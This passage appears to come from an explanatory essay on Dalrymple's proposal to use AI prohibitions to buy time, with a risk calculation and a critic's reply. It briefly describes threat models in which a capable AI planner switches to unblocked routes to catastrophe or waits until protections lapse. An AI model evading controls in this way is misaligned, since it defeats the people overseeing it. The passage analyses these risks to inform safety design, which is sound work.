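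Dalrymple proposes a more modest use for prohibitions, which is to give people time to work on the harder problem of human values. A system could do this by preventing catastrophe and performing a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. Even a partial list of prohibitions can help. If ten independent dangers each had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a decade, the total risk would be about 18%. Eliminating seven of them would lower it to about 6%.

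This calculation assumes that blocking one route doesn't make another more likely. That is reasonable for accidents but not for a capable planner, which may switch to one of the three remaining routes. A commenter argued that buying time has a similar problem, since a hostile AI can also wait until the protection ends. The protection would therefore have to stop people from building powerful AI systems without approval. Dalrymple's plan includes worldwide limits on computing power for this purpose, but governments would have to agree on and enforce them.

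The critic also thinks rules can help as one engineering technique among several, so the disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on them. Relying on them too much could worsen the dangers that the list omits. For example, a council with certificates for contamination, pumps and deadlines may see little reason to keep paying a crew that can run the station by hand.
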